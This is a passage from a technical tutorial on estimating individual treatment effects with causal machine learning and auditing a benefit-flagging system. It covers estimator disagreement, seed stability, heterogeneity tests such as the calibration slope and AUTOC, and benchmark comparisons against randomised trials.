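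Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to conditional effects in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*. They used a causal tree to divide two datasets into 468 and 173 subgroups. They then compared four meta-learners and an uplift tree, and found pairs with comparable accuracy whose estimates differed by more than 0.04 in at least 1% of cases. Because they searched for such disagreement, this shows that it can happen but not how common it is.

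They also propose a way to settle the disagreement. Suppose one estimator puts the average effect at 0.18 and another puts it at 0.06 for a group of 400 claimants, half of them flagged. In the log, 30% of the flagged claimants and 20% of the unflagged ones lost payments, a difference of 0.10. The first estimate is further from this difference, so the procedure subtracts 0.08 from that estimator's estimate for everyone in the group. It repeats this for other groups where the two disagree until few disagreements remain. In the experiments, this took between 1 and 18 rounds and removed nearly all disagreement.

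This is a sensible use of group data, but an estimate can agree with the group data and still be wrong. The observed difference of 0.10 has a standard error of 0.043, so it is barely precise enough to distinguish 0.06 from 0.18. The procedure also assumes that the treatment caused the whole difference between treated and untreated people. In office B, where caseworkers flagged claims with missing documents, it would move both estimators towards 0.34 even though the true effect was 0.10.

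### Different estimators, same people

Several studies have fitted many estimators to one dataset without first looking for disagreement. *CATE meets ML* (2021) used data on microcredit, and Salditt and colleagues used their data on adolescents' counselling. The last column converts each correlation ρ into how often two estimators would put a person on opposite sides of their respective averages. For normally distributed estimates, this is arccos(ρ)/π, which equals 50% for two unrelated estimators.

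| Data | Estimators | Correlation | Opposite sides of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | X- and T-learner | 0.73 | 24% |
| Microcredit | DR- and R-learner | 0.57 | 31% |
| Microcredit | T- and X-learner | 0.50 | 33% |
| Microcredit | Causal BART and R-learner | 0.15 | 45% |
| Counselling | S-learner and each of the others | 0.07 to 0.17 | 45% to 48% |

Even the best-matched pair, the T-learner and the X-learner, would disagree about whether the effect was above or below average for roughly a quarter of adolescents. Some of their agreement arises because the X-learner starts from the T-learner's two outcome models. Salditt and colleagues found that the overall distributions of the estimates were similar, so comparing histograms would not have revealed the disagreements about individuals.

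Other studies found much more agreement. *Machine learning-based causal models for predicting the response of individual patients* used four methods to estimate how well dexamethasone prevents nausea and vomiting after surgery, and their estimates correlated strongly across patients. *Optimal individualized decision rules from a multi-arm trial* compared five methods for choosing how long each male blood donor should wait between donations, and in most cases found "substantial" or "almost perfect" agreement. Choosing one of a few intervals is easier than estimating an effect, because a donor's best interval can stay the same even when the estimated benefits change a lot.

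Agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks when they all use the same data. If an unusual run of interruptions among claimants in their fifties makes flags look harmful, it will do so in both a causal forest and an R-learner. A high correlation also doesn't show that two methods' estimates are similar in size, because the correlation can be 1 even when one set of estimates is exactly twice the other.

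*Causaltoolbox* (2018) shows why it helps to check patterns on new people. It fitted 28 estimators to data from an education study. Many, but not all, suggested that the programme worked better in schools where fixed mindsets were less common. The estimates also suggested that schools with middling achievement benefited most. In data set aside for validation, the mindset difference held up even though the estimators had disagreed about it, with effects of 0.31 and 0.21 in the two groups of pupils. None of the differences between achievement groups was statistically significant.

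Simulations can show which estimators are closer to the truth. Miratrix, Polskaia and colleagues (2025) compared 18 methods in *Comparing Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Trials*. They fitted nine methods to data from two real education trials, then used each method's estimates in turn as the true effects in an artificial population, so that no single method had the advantage throughout. They drew experiments with 1,000 to 5,000 people from these populations and assigned treatment at random, which ruled out confounding. They also assumed that people with the same record had the same effect, which is the best case for individual estimates.

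In the table, 100 is the median for all methods, and lower numbers are better. The last column shows how often a method had a lower typical error than giving everyone the estimated average effect.

| Method | Typical error | Bias | Standard error | Beat the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-learner with BART | 83 | 93 | 72 | 97% |
| Causal forest | 90 | 90 | 98 | 95% |
| R-learner with lasso | 90 | 101 | 80 | 86% |
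| Average effect for everyone | 109 | 149 | 40 | – |
| T-learner with random forest | 111 | 78 | 159 | 42% |
| T-learner with BART | 124 | 61 | 202 | 28% |
| Regression with all pairwise interactions | 283 | 88 | 495 | 3% |

BART ranged from the best method to one of the worst, depending on the meta-learner it was used with. The T-learner with BART had the lowest bias in the table, but its standard error was almost three times that of the S-learner with BART. Athey and Wager point out that visible variation in a causal forest's estimates does not automatically make them better than the overall average.

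Some methods estimated widely varying effects even when the true effect was the same for everyone. In that case, ordinary regression with treatment interactions had standard errors that sometimes exceeded 0.30 standard deviations of the outcome. By comparison, the true effects in the main simulations with continuous outcomes varied by only 0.2 standard deviations. Adding irrelevant characteristics made the regression estimates noisier, while causal forests and the S-learner with BART were less affected.

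Even good methods often misidentified the people with the largest effects. The best average rank correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.55. According to Miratrix and colleagues, a correlation of 0.5 meant that roughly 55% to 65% of the people ranked in the top fifth belonged there. That share depends on the shape of the distributions, and would be about 44% if effects and estimates were normally distributed. If an agency used such estimates to pay compensation to the top fifth, about half the money could go to people who don't belong there.

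### Random seeds

An estimate can change even when the data and method stay the same, because causal forests, cross-fitting and neural networks all involve random choices. The *seed* is the number that determines these choices, so analysts who use the same software and seed should get the same result.

*Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (Williams and Schuler, 2026) describes how changing the random seed can be abused. In its example, a statistician finds that a drug has no effect, changes the seed, finds a significant effect and submits that result. An agency could do the same to avoid reporting a troubling estimate.

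A method is called seed-stable if two random seeds rarely give predictions that differ by more than a chosen tolerance. One experiment trained a small neural network on the same 100 people with 1,000 different seeds and predicted one further person's risk. About 75% of pairs of seeds gave predictions more than 10 percentage points apart.

Their remedy is *bagging*, which means training many models on random subsets of the data, each with its own seed, and averaging their predictions. With 320 models, each trained on two thirds of the people, no pair of seeds differed by more than 10 points. The number came from a guarantee they proved for any method whose predictions lie between 0 and 1. To keep the predictions for k people within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to average

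$$V\ge\frac{\log(2k/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}\Bigl(4v^2+\tfrac23\epsilon\Bigr)$$

models, where v² is the variance of a single model's prediction over seeds and subsets. The variance cannot exceed 1/4. In the worst case, keeping the predictions for 20,000 claimants within 5 points with 95% probability would take about 5,600 models. The proof needs only bounded predictions, so the same reasoning applies to effect estimates between −1 and 1, but these would take about four times as many models.

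In a second experiment, where the treatment had no effect, Williams and Schuler estimated the average effect from 100 people, using random forests and a method that divides by the propensity. With the data split into two parts for cross-fitting, 90.5% of pairs of seeds gave estimates more than 1 point apart. Averaging the final estimates over 80 seeds barely changed this share, perhaps because a few extreme estimates dominated the averages. A version of bagging that keeps adding models until the result is stable enough reduced the share to 1.04%, close to the target of 1%, in about 20 seconds. Averaging over 80 seeds also worked when each person's predictions came from models fitted to everyone else, but that took about ten minutes.

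Neither experiment tested individual effects. Many applied studies also check only whether the average effect changes with the random seed. *To Adopt or Not to Adopt* (2026), which studies how the euro affected trade, refitted a causal forest with 20 seeds and found average effects between 0.193 and 0.221. The average varied little, but individual estimates could have varied much more, since increases and decreases cancel out in the average.

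### What averaging over seeds leaves unchanged

Suppose an auditor averages one claimant's estimate over K seeds. If the seeds are independent, the expected squared error of the result is

$$\text{bias}^2+V_{\text{sample}}+\frac{V_{\text{seed}}}{K}.$$

The bias comes from the estimator and any hidden confounding. $V_{\text{sample}}$ is the variance due to which claimants happen to be in the log and what happened to them. Only the seed variance shrinks as K grows.

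Suppose a person's estimate has a sampling standard error of 6.1 percentage points, a standard deviation across random seeds of 3 points, and no bias. Two runs with one seed each typically differ by about 4 points. Averaging each run over 100 seeds reduces that difference to about 0.4 points but reduces the estimate's typical error only from 6.8 to 6.1 points, so the estimate looks much more dependable than it is.

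| What changes | What stays the same | What reduces the variation |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Log and estimator | More trees, bagging or averaging over seeds |
| Sample | Estimator | More comparable claimants |
| Estimator | Log | Evidence about which estimator is right |

An auditor can see the sampling variation by using the *bootstrap*, which involves drawing new samples from the log with replacement and refitting the estimator to each one. *CATE meets ML* did this and found that the meta-learners' estimates varied so much between samples that apparent differences between people might not have been significant.

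An estimator can also be wrong without varying. The two ridge regressions in the paperwork example use no random numbers once the analyst has fixed the penalty, so they would give the same false effect of −0.4x on every run. Averaging several different estimators would reduce that error, but it would keep any error they share, including the effect of a missing document that none of them has data on.

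### The AI Act and accuracy for specific persons

The EU AI Act has brought predictive multiplicity into discussions of what AI providers must disclose. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. The technical documentation required by Article 11 and Annex IV must include "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons". Article 13 requires similar information, "when appropriate", in the instructions for organisations that use the system.

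Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that overall accuracy is not enough, because equally accurate models that give a person conflicting predictions cannot make a reliable prediction for that person. They recommend that providers let the users of a system check for such conflicts for everyone it assesses, and that people review the cases with high conflict. They acknowledge that the Act does not currently require users to check every case.

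Their reading is plausible, but the Act's full phrase is "specific persons or groups of persons", so a provider could argue that accuracy figures for age bands or disability groups are enough. The Act also gives no method for choosing the specific persons or measuring accuracy for one of them.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that affect access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, it is 2 August 2028.

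The proposed measure is the *conflict ratio*. If $n_1$ models in the Rashomon set would flag a claimant and $n_0$ would not, it is

$$c=\frac{\min(n_1,n_0)}{n_1+n_0}.$$

A ratio of 0 means all the models agree, and 0.5 means they are evenly split. If 152 of 253 models would flag a claimant and the other 101 would not, the ratio is 101/253, or about 0.40.

Frohnapfel and colleagues build the set by training many models and keeping those with accuracy close to the best. In one test, they trained 253 decision trees on American census survey data to predict whether people had jobs. They found fewer conflicting predictions when they varied only the seed and settings than when they also resampled the training data. In another test on data about criminal defendants, 48% of people received conflicting predictions from a set of 500 models. A complete search found more than two million models but raised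 this share only to 52%, so a modest number of models may be enough to find most conflicts.

The number of conflicts depends on how close to the best model the others must be. In the employment test, the best model was right 77.6% of the time, and the researchers kept any model within 10 percentage points of it. A company would probably not consider a model with 68% accuracy an equally good alternative. A narrower limit would usually reveal fewer conflicts.

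A low ratio also doesn't mean that a prediction is correct. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) point out in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* that models can agree and all be wrong. In their study of systems that send doubtful predictions to human experts, combining several models left fewer wrong predictions unchecked than relying on one, but sent moderately more cases to experts. However, two small sets of models drawn in the same way can still disagree.

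The Act's accuracy provisions and the conflict ratio concern whether a system predicts reliably for a person, not what its decision did to them. A system could predict benefit errors perfectly and still cause needless interruptions, or predict them badly and have no effect because caseworkers ignore it.

An auditor could adapt the conflict ratio to effects by refitting an estimator to resampled logs and counting how often a claimant's estimated effect is positive or negative. In this section's first example, where a flag adds 0.10 to everyone's risk, a claimant with an estimate of 0.02 would get a negative effect in about 37% of the refits, for a conflict ratio of 0.37. A claimant with an estimate of 0.22 would almost never get a negative effect, for a ratio close to 0. The second estimate would look far more reliable, although it is further from the true effect of 0.10.

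## Statistical tests of whether effects really differ

A histogram of estimated effects cannot show whether the true effects vary. *HTE I*, a tutorial chapter on causal forests, warns against drawing conclusions from either a wide or a narrow one. The spread in a wide histogram may be only noise. In one case, estimates ranged from −2 to 22 percentage points even though the flag added 10 points to everyone's risk. A narrow histogram may result from too little data to detect real differences.

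A better check is whether people with higher estimates really have larger effects. Nobody can observe this for one person, but a randomised trial can show it on average. Suppose the agency has run a trial in which it flagged claims at random.

### Why the test needs fresh data

The outcomes used to fit a model cannot also test it, because they contain the same errors that made the highest estimates in the noise example twice as large as the true effect. Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, therefore split the data at random into two parts. The analyst fits a model to one part, uses it unchanged to predict effects for the people in the other part, and tests those predictions against their outcomes. The test is valid even if the model is biased or badly tuned. The older safeguard, which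 medical journals require, is to name the subgroups before seeing the data, but it misses differences nobody anticipated.

### The calibration slope

The *best linear predictor* test checks whether the predicted differences are the right size. Its inputs are each person's outcome, treatment, propensity and predicted effect $S_i$ from the frozen model. The analyst fits the regression

$$Y_i=a+b\,B_i+\beta_1\{T_i-e(X_i)\}+\beta_2\{T_i-e(X_i)\}(S_i-\bar S)+\varepsilon_i,$$

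where $B_i$ is a prediction of the outcome without treatment, which reduces noise. If the propensity varies, each person gets a weight of $1/[e(X_i)\{1-e(X_i)\}]$. The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the average effect, and the slope is

$$\beta_2=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}\{\tau(X),S\}}{\operatorname{Var}(S)}.$$

As in the financial-aid experiment, a slope of 1 means that the predicted differences are right on average. A slope of 0.5 means that they are twice as large as the real ones. A slope of 0 means that the predictions are unrelated to the real differences, either because the model fit only noise or because effects do not vary. The p-value usually reported with the slope is the probability of getting an estimate at least as high as the observed one if the true slope were 0.

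If the predictions are the true conditional effects plus unrelated noise, the slope equals the share of the predictions' variance that comes from the true effects. Predictions that are too similar to one another, like those of the fixed-effects forests, can have a slope above 1.

The slope can be 1 even when the model misses some differences in effects. Suppose effects depend on both age and earnings, but the model uses only age. If it estimates the differences by age correctly, the slope is 1 even though the model misses all the variation with earnings.

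*HTE I* applies the test to a survey experiment that randomised whether a question about government spending mentioned "welfare" or "assistance to the poor". The slope was 0.91 with a standard error of 0.05, which is strong evidence that the forest's predictions tracked real differences in the effect and were close to the right size.

### Effects in groups sorted by prediction

Sorted-group effects are easier to explain to a court or an agency. The analyst ranks the people in the fresh data by predicted effect, divides them into groups such as fifths, and estimates the average effect in each:

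$$\gamma_k=\mathbb{E}[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid \text{group }k],\qquad k=1,\dots,K.$$

In a trial where everyone has the same chance of treatment, the estimated effect for each group is the average outcome of its treated members minus that of its untreated members. The analyst can test whether the effects in the top and bottom groups differ, or whether all the groups have the same effect. In the survey experiment, the wording changed answers by 44 percentage points in the fifth of respondents with the largest predicted effect and by 21 points in the fifth with the smallest.

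Results are much less stable in small datasets. Imai used three models to test whether effects were equal across fifths of the participants in a job-training trial with 722 people. The table shows the p-values from a single split and from cross-fitting, where each of three parts of the data is used to test a model fitted to the other two.

| Model | Single split | Cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Causal forest | 0.082 | below 0.001 |
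| BART | 0.737 | 0.803 |
| Lasso | 0.362 | 0.056 |

An analyst's conclusion would depend on the method, because the cross-fitted forest gave strong evidence that effects differ and BART gave none. The forest's groups were also out of order, with estimated effects on annual earnings of −$3,720, $1,050, $5,320, −$2,640 and $4,550 from the lowest predicted effects to the highest. Rejecting equal effects therefore does not show that the model ranked people correctly. Imai and Li's *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) develops tests for sorted groups and warns that machine learning may miss real differences in small samples with many characteristics.

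### Luck in the split

The result of a single split can depend on chance, and an analyst can keep trying new splits until the result looks right. Chernozhukov and colleagues repeat the split many times and report the median estimate and twice the median p-value. If five splits gave p-values of 0.01, 0.03, 0.04, 0.20 and 0.35, they would report 0.08.

Doubling the median p-value accounts for the splits sharing data. If effects do not differ, each split has a 2.5% chance of a p-value of 0.025 or less. The median can be that low only if at least half of the splits have such p-values. This can happen in at most 5% of datasets, since otherwise more than 2.5% of all splits across datasets would have p-values that low. The method limits false positives but can waste information, because it does not combine several weak results in the same direction into stronger evidence.

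Cross-fitting uses everyone's outcomes for testing, but the results from its parts, called folds, are not independent. When the treatment effect is the same for everyone, noise in each fold still influences how people in the other folds are ranked. In *Sequential Validation of Treatment Heterogeneity*, Wager (2024) simulated trials of 1,000 people, using causal forests and five folds, to compare three ways of combining the results. One was a *sequential* method that tests each fold with a model fitted only to earlier folds.

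| Method | False alarms when effects were equal (target 5%) | Real differences detected |
|---|---|---|
| Treat folds as independent | 9.68% | 83.40% |
| Median p-value | 0.16% | 21.14% |
| Sequential | 5.21% | 65.52% |

He and Yan (2026), in *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests*, proved that the test statistic can have a non-normal distribution, in addition to an underestimated variance. With one characteristic and two folds, the distribution has two peaks, and the slope test rejects equal effects almost twice as often as it should. This contradicts a theorem of Imai and Li's, so the forest's tiny p-value in the job-training data calls for some caution. He and Yan's remedy, *joint calibration*, simulates the noise in ranking people together with the noise in evaluating that ranking, and compares the real statistic with the simulated ones. An auditor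 with plenty of data can avoid the problem by reserving part of the data only for testing.

### Rank-weighted effects and Qini curves

Sorted groups require a choice of how many groups to use. *Rank-weighted average treatment effects* avoid it by looking at every possible cutoff. Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, start from the *targeting operator characteristic*, or TOC. For a score that ranks people, it is

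$$\text{TOC}(u)=\mathbb{E}[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid \text{top share }u]-\mathbb{E}[Y(1)-Y(0)].$$

At u = 0.1, this is how much larger the average effect is in the top tenth than in the whole population. Two common summaries are

$$\text{AUTOC}=\int_0^1\text{TOC}(u)\,du,\qquad \text{Qini}=\int_0^1u\,\text{TOC}(u)\,du.$$

AUTOC and the Qini coefficient are both 0 if the score is unrelated to people's effects. The Qini coefficient comes from marketing, where a *Qini curve* plots the total gain from treating the top-scoring share u of people. The coefficient is the area between that curve and the straight line expected from treating people in random order. *Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (2026) notes that AUTOC puts relatively more weight on the people ranked highest.

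The choice matters if harm falls mainly on a few people. In both rows below, a flag raises the average risk by 7.5 points and the score ranks everyone correctly.

| Effect of a flag | AUTOC | Qini |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points for a tenth of claimants, 5 for the rest | 0.058 | 0.011 |
| 12 points for half of claimants, 3 for the rest | 0.031 | 0.011 |

If outcomes are equally noisy for everyone, the AUTOC estimate would be about 50% more standard errors from zero than the Qini estimate in the first row, and about 20% fewer in the second. An auditor looking for a small, badly harmed group should therefore prefer AUTOC and make that choice before seeing the results.

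The score can be something other than an effect estimate. For example, an auditor could rank claimants by the agency's own risk score and test whether flags do more harm to those who score highest. Yadlowsky and colleagues tested several rankings and found no significant differences in effects in two blood-pressure trials, but robust differences for some campaigns in a large advertising trial.

Rank-weighted effects such as AUTOC cannot detect exaggerated predictions, because they use only the order of the predictions. Multiplying every prediction by ten leaves AUTOC unchanged but reduces the calibration slope to a tenth of its value.

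### The c-for-benefit

Medical researchers also use the *c-for-benefit*, which measures how well predictions rank pairs of people. The analyst matches each treated person with an untreated person who has a similar predicted effect. The difference between their outcomes is the pair's observed effect, which is −1, 0 or 1 for a yes-or-no outcome. The analyst then compares each pair with every other pair that has a different observed effect. The c-for-benefit is the share of these comparisons in which the pair with the larger predicted effect also has the larger observed effect. Analysts usually read a value of 0.5 as no better than chance.

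A pair's observed effect compares two different people, so it is very noisy, and even perfect predictions can score poorly. Suppose one in five claimants would lose payments without a flag, and a flag raises that risk by 20 percentage points for half of the claimants and does not change it for the rest. A model that predicted these conditional effects exactly would score only 0.58 if tied predictions count as half right.

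The measure can also move away from 0.5 when effects are equal. Suppose a flag adds 10 percentage points to everyone's risk of harm, but half of the claimants start at a risk of 0% and half at 50%. A model that wrongly predicts larger effects for the second half would be scored as right in 52% of comparisons between the halves. The calibration slope or sorted groups would usually be more useful in an audit, since their results are in percentage points of harm.

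### A food subsidy trial

A 2019 trial in British Columbia gave low-income adults $21 a week in coupons for farmers' markets. In *Causal Forests in Practice*, Aktary, Lalani and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 263 participants who had diet quality scores, which could range from 0 to 100. The coupons' average effect on the score was −0.78 points, with a 95% interval from −3.89 to 2.33. They then fitted a causal forest with 12 characteristics to see whether the coupons had helped some people more than others.

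The forest's estimates varied visibly between people, but none of the tests found a difference.

| Test | Estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration slope | 0.44 | p = 0.27 |
| Effect in the high-prediction half minus the low half | −2.25 | 95% interval −13.53 to 9.03 |
| AUTOC | −1.02 | p = 0.77 |

Aktary and colleagues describe the predictions as poorly calibrated, but the data are too weak to show this. If the estimated slope of 0.44 were exact, the forest would have exaggerated real differences by a factor of about two. The p-value only tests whether the slope differs from 0, however, and predictions of the right size would give a slope of 1. If the test was one-sided, as it is in grf, the standard error was about 0.7, and a 95% interval would run from roughly −1 to 1.9. That interval includes both 1 and 0, the slope expected if the predictions were pure noise.

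The other two estimates are negative, which would suggest that the forest ranked people in the wrong order, but they are just as uncertain. The researchers kept 30% of participants, or about 79 people, for testing, so each half had about 40 people, of whom only about 20 had received coupons. The interval is consistent with the high-prediction half having gained anywhere from 13 points less to 9 points more than the other half.

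### Why a failed test does not show equal effects

Aktary and colleagues also simulated how often the slope test would detect a 5-point difference in effect between participants with more and less education. The test detected it 40% of the time with 263 people and needed about 1,050 people to detect it 80% of the time.

A negative result from such a small trial is only weak evidence that effects are the same for everyone. Suppose an auditor initially thought effects were equally likely to differ by this much or not at all. After a negative result from a test with 40% power, the probability of a difference would fall from 50% to about 39%. With 80% power, it would fall to about 17%.

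Detecting a difference between effects takes far more data than detecting an average effect. Suppose half of the claimants in a trial get flags and outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.4. Detecting an average effect of 5 points with 80% power takes about 2,000 claimants. Detecting a 5-point difference between the effects in two halves of the population takes about 8,000, even if the model puts everyone in the correct half, and all of them must be claimants kept for testing. An agency that reports "no evidence of different effects" should therefore report how large a difference its test could have detected.

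### Checking observational estimates against a trial

The same weakness has the opposite consequence in Cui and Yang's goodness-of-fit test, which compares a model fitted to observational data with a randomised trial. The test starts from the assumption that the model is right, so a trial that is too small lets bad models pass. For K groups of trial participants, the statistic is

$$Q=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\frac{\text{trial effect}_k-\text{average prediction}_k}{\text{standard error}_k}\right)^2.$$

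If the model is right, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with K degrees of freedom. Suppose a model predicts effects of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.34 in three groups, and the trial finds 0.12, 0.15 and 0.10, each with a standard error of 0.08. Then Q is about 9.5 and the p-value is 0.02. Nearly all of Q comes from the third group. A second version of the test uses only the largest gap, which helps when a model is wrong about only one or two groups.

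Cui and Yang tried the test on data from a trial that assigned 4,218 first-grade pupils in Tennessee to small or regular classes. They kept a tenth of the pupils as the trial sample and fitted four models to the rest. They then created hidden confounding by making class size in the larger sample depend on school characteristics that they left out of the models. The table gives average p-values with three groups.

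| Model | No hidden confounding | Hidden confounding |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | below 0.0001 | 0.041 |
| Ridge regression | 0.31 | 0.005 |
| Causal forest | 0.46 | 0.007 |
| R-learner with boosting | 0.026 | 0.018 |

The test detected the confounding in all four models, but it also rejected two of them when there was no confounding, because those two estimated the effects badly. A model can pass despite wrong estimates, because errors in opposite directions can cancel within a group.

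### When averaged predictions miss a group's effect

Auditors might estimate the effect for a named group, such as claimants over 60, by averaging its members' individual predictions. Persson, Bakker and colleagues (2026) show in *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* that this average can be wrong even when the model is correctly specified and fitted to data from a randomised experiment.

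The reason depends on how the analyst measures effects. When effects are differences, such as percentage points, the average of the true conditional effects over a group equals the group effect, so the problem is estimation error. A model fitted for accuracy over the whole population can have errors that cancel overall but not within a group, and penalties tend to pull estimates for small groups towards the overall average. In the earlier lasso example, a flag added 30 points for 5% of claimants, but the model estimated 11 for everyone, so its average estimate for that 5% was also 11.

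When effects are ratios, averaging can fail even if every prediction is exactly right. Suppose a group has two equally common kinds of record. A flag raises the risk from 10% to 30% for the first kind and leaves it at 40% for the second. The ratios are 3 and 1, which average 2, but the group's overall risk rises from 25% to 35%, a ratio of 1.4. Weighting each ratio by the risk without a flag gives the right answer:

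$$\frac{0.10\times3+0.40\times1}{0.10+0.40}=1.4.$$

The unweighted average can be too low as well as too high, although Persson and colleagues state that it can only be too high. If the risk stayed at 10% for the first kind and doubled from 40% to 80% for the second, the average ratio would be 1.5 but the group's ratio would be 1.8.

To detect the bias, they subtract the group's effect in an experiment from its average prediction, after any weighting, and test whether the difference is zero. Subtracting the whole difference from every prediction in the group would remove the bias on average, but it would also add the experiment's noise, especially in small groups. They therefore subtract only a fraction of it. If $b_g$ is the bias and $\sigma_g$ the standard error of its estimate, the best fraction for minimising squared error is

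$$\frac{b_g^2}{b_g^2+\sigma_g^2}.$$

In the lasso example, suppose the small group's effect in a trial is estimated at 30 points, and the estimated bias of −19 has a standard error of 8. Using −19 for the unknown bias gives a fraction of 0.85, which moves the group's average prediction from 11 to about 27. If the standard error were 19, the fraction would be 0.5 and the corrected average would be 20.5.

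Persson and colleagues applied this to an experiment at the travel company Booking.com with 18.5 million user sessions in each arm. The model's predictions varied much less between countries than the experimental effects did. Full correction reduced the largest overestimate but made the largest underestimate worse. Partial correction avoided this and brought the predictions closest to the experimental effects in data kept for evaluation.

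The correction is useful for a company that wants to keep using its model. An auditor who already has a trial estimate for the group can report that estimate instead, with its confidence interval. The correction also shifts every individual estimate in the group by the same amount, so it does not fix errors in the differences between individuals.

### What a passed test supports

Suppose a forest's predictions pass the slope test in a large trial, and flags raise the risk by 15 points in the top fifth of predictions and by 5 points in the bottom fifth. The auditor can then say that flags do more harm, on average, to people with records like those in the top fifth. The agency could use the ranking to decide which cases to check first.

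The auditor still cannot say what a flag did to Ruth. Imai separates the expected squared error for a person with record x into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(\tau_i-\hat\tau(x))^2\mid X_i=x]=\mathbb{E}[(\tau_i-\tau(x))^2\mid X_i=x]+(\tau(x)-\hat\tau(x))^2,$$

where $\tau_i$ is the person's own effect. The first part is the variation among people with the same record, and the second is the error in the estimated conditional effect. The tests in this section provide evidence only about the second part, and mostly only on average over many records.

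Even claims about groups need more support if the test data come from a log instead of a trial. *HTE I* notes that its methods also work on observational data if unconfoundedness and overlap hold. If they do not, fresh data from the same log will have the same bias as the data used to fit the model. In the two offices with missing documents, a flag added 10 points everywhere, but a model fitted to the log would predict effects of 0.10 in office A and 0.34 in office B. With equal numbers of claimants in each office and enough data to ignore noise, the tests would give these results.

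| Test of the same predictions | Fresh data from the log | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0 |
| Office B's effect minus office A's | 0.24 | 0 |
| AUTOC | 0.083 | 0 |
| Qini | 0.030 | 0 |

The model passes every test on the log with a perfect slope, although the difference it predicts does not exist.

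## How the estimators perform when checked against randomised trials

Researchers have also used randomised trials to test many estimators at once. They fit the estimators to one dataset and compare the predictions with outcomes in trial data not used for fitting.

### Turning twelve trials into 43,200 biased samples

Yu and Sun (2024), in *Do Contemporary Causal Inference Models Capture Real-World Heterogeneity?*, started with 12 randomised experiments. Eight tested how the wording of a question changed answers in an American social survey. The others covered online advertising, marketing emails, credit card payment plans and aspirin for stroke. The smallest had about 19,000 people.

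For each experiment, they set aside some data for testing and drew samples from the rest, making a person's chance of inclusion depend on both their treatment and their characteristics. Suppose an agency had flagged claims by tossing a coin. An analyst could keep most of the flagged claimants with varying earnings but only a few of those with steady earnings, and do the reverse for unflagged claimants. The resulting data would look like the log of a system that targets people with varying earnings.

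The sampling used only recorded characteristics and gave everyone some chance of inclusion, so unconfoundedness and overlap held in every sample. An auditor can rarely count on either condition. The sampling also made some kinds of people rarer in the training data than in the test data, and the models had to predict effects for them.

The samples had 1,000 to 8,000 people, of whom 10%, 50% or 90% had received the treatment, and the rule linking treatment to characteristics had three levels of complexity. Each experiment had 100 samples for each of the 36 combinations of these settings, which made 43,200 samples across all the experiments. Yu and Sun fitted 16 models to every sample.

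### Measuring error without knowing the true effects

The mean squared error of a set of estimates depends on the true conditional effects, which nobody knows in real data. Yu and Sun split it into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(\tau(X)-\hat\tau(X))^2]=\mathbb{E}[\tau(X)^2]+Q,\qquad Q=\mathbb{E}[\hat\tau(X)^2]-2\,\mathbb{E}[\tau(X)\hat\tau(X)].$$

The first part is the same for every estimator, so Q ranks estimators in the same order as the mean squared error. Q still contains the true effect, but the transformed outcome $Y^*$ from uplift modelling can stand in for it on average. In a trial the propensity is known, so anyone can calculate

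$$\hat Q=\frac1N\sum_i\bigl\{\hat\tau(X_i)^2-2\,\hat\tau(X_i)\,Y_i^*\bigr\}.$$

Estimating an effect of zero for everyone gives a Q of 0, so a positive Q means the estimates are worse than assuming the treatment does nothing. The table shows four sets of estimates for a flag that raises everyone's risk by 0.10.

| Estimates | Mean squared error | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for everyone | 0.0100 | 0 |
| 0.12 for everyone | 0.0004 | −0.0096 |
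| 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.06 | 0.0036 | −0.0064 |
| 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.12 | 0.0144 | +0.0044 |

The estimates in the last row are right on average, but an auditor would make smaller errors by assuming that flags have no effect. The estimates in the third row are more accurate than that assumption, but using the same slightly wrong number for every case would be more accurate still.

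For the benchmark, Yu and Sun used a less noisy version of $\hat Q$ that makes the same kind of correction as the DR-learner. They also checked the measure on simulated data, where they knew the true effects. Its rankings were closer to the true rankings than those of other measures, and they became more accurate with more test data.

### Most estimates were worse than assuming no effect

Of all the estimates, 62% had a larger error than predicting zero effect for everyone, and the difference was statistically significant in 94% of those cases. The table gives the rates for ten of the models, excluding the 4% of samples in which all 16 models did worse than predicting zero. XGBoost is a form of boosting. Double machine learning regresses outcome residuals on treatment residuals, much as the R-learner does.

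| Model | Worse than zero | Best of the 16 models |
|---|---|---|
| S-learner, XGBoost | 6.3% | 25.5% |
| S-learner, ridge | 31.2% | 12.9% |
| DragonNet, a neural network | 43.8% | 12.1% |
| Double machine learning, lasso | 48.4% | 8.0% |
| S-learner, XGBoost, with explicit interactions | 51.8% | 6.4% |
| DR-learner, ridge | 59.2% | 6.1% |
| T-learner, ridge | 64.1% | 4.3% |
| Causal forest | 76.0% | 0.5% |
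| R-learner, XGBoost | 84.6% | 0.3% |
| Double machine learning, XGBoost | 99.0% | 0% |

Yu and Sun also compared the models with a constant effect for everyone, estimated using double machine learning with a lasso. This baseline beat zero in 25,440 samples, and only 20% of the estimates in those samples beat the baseline. In the other 41% of samples, the baseline did no better than zero.

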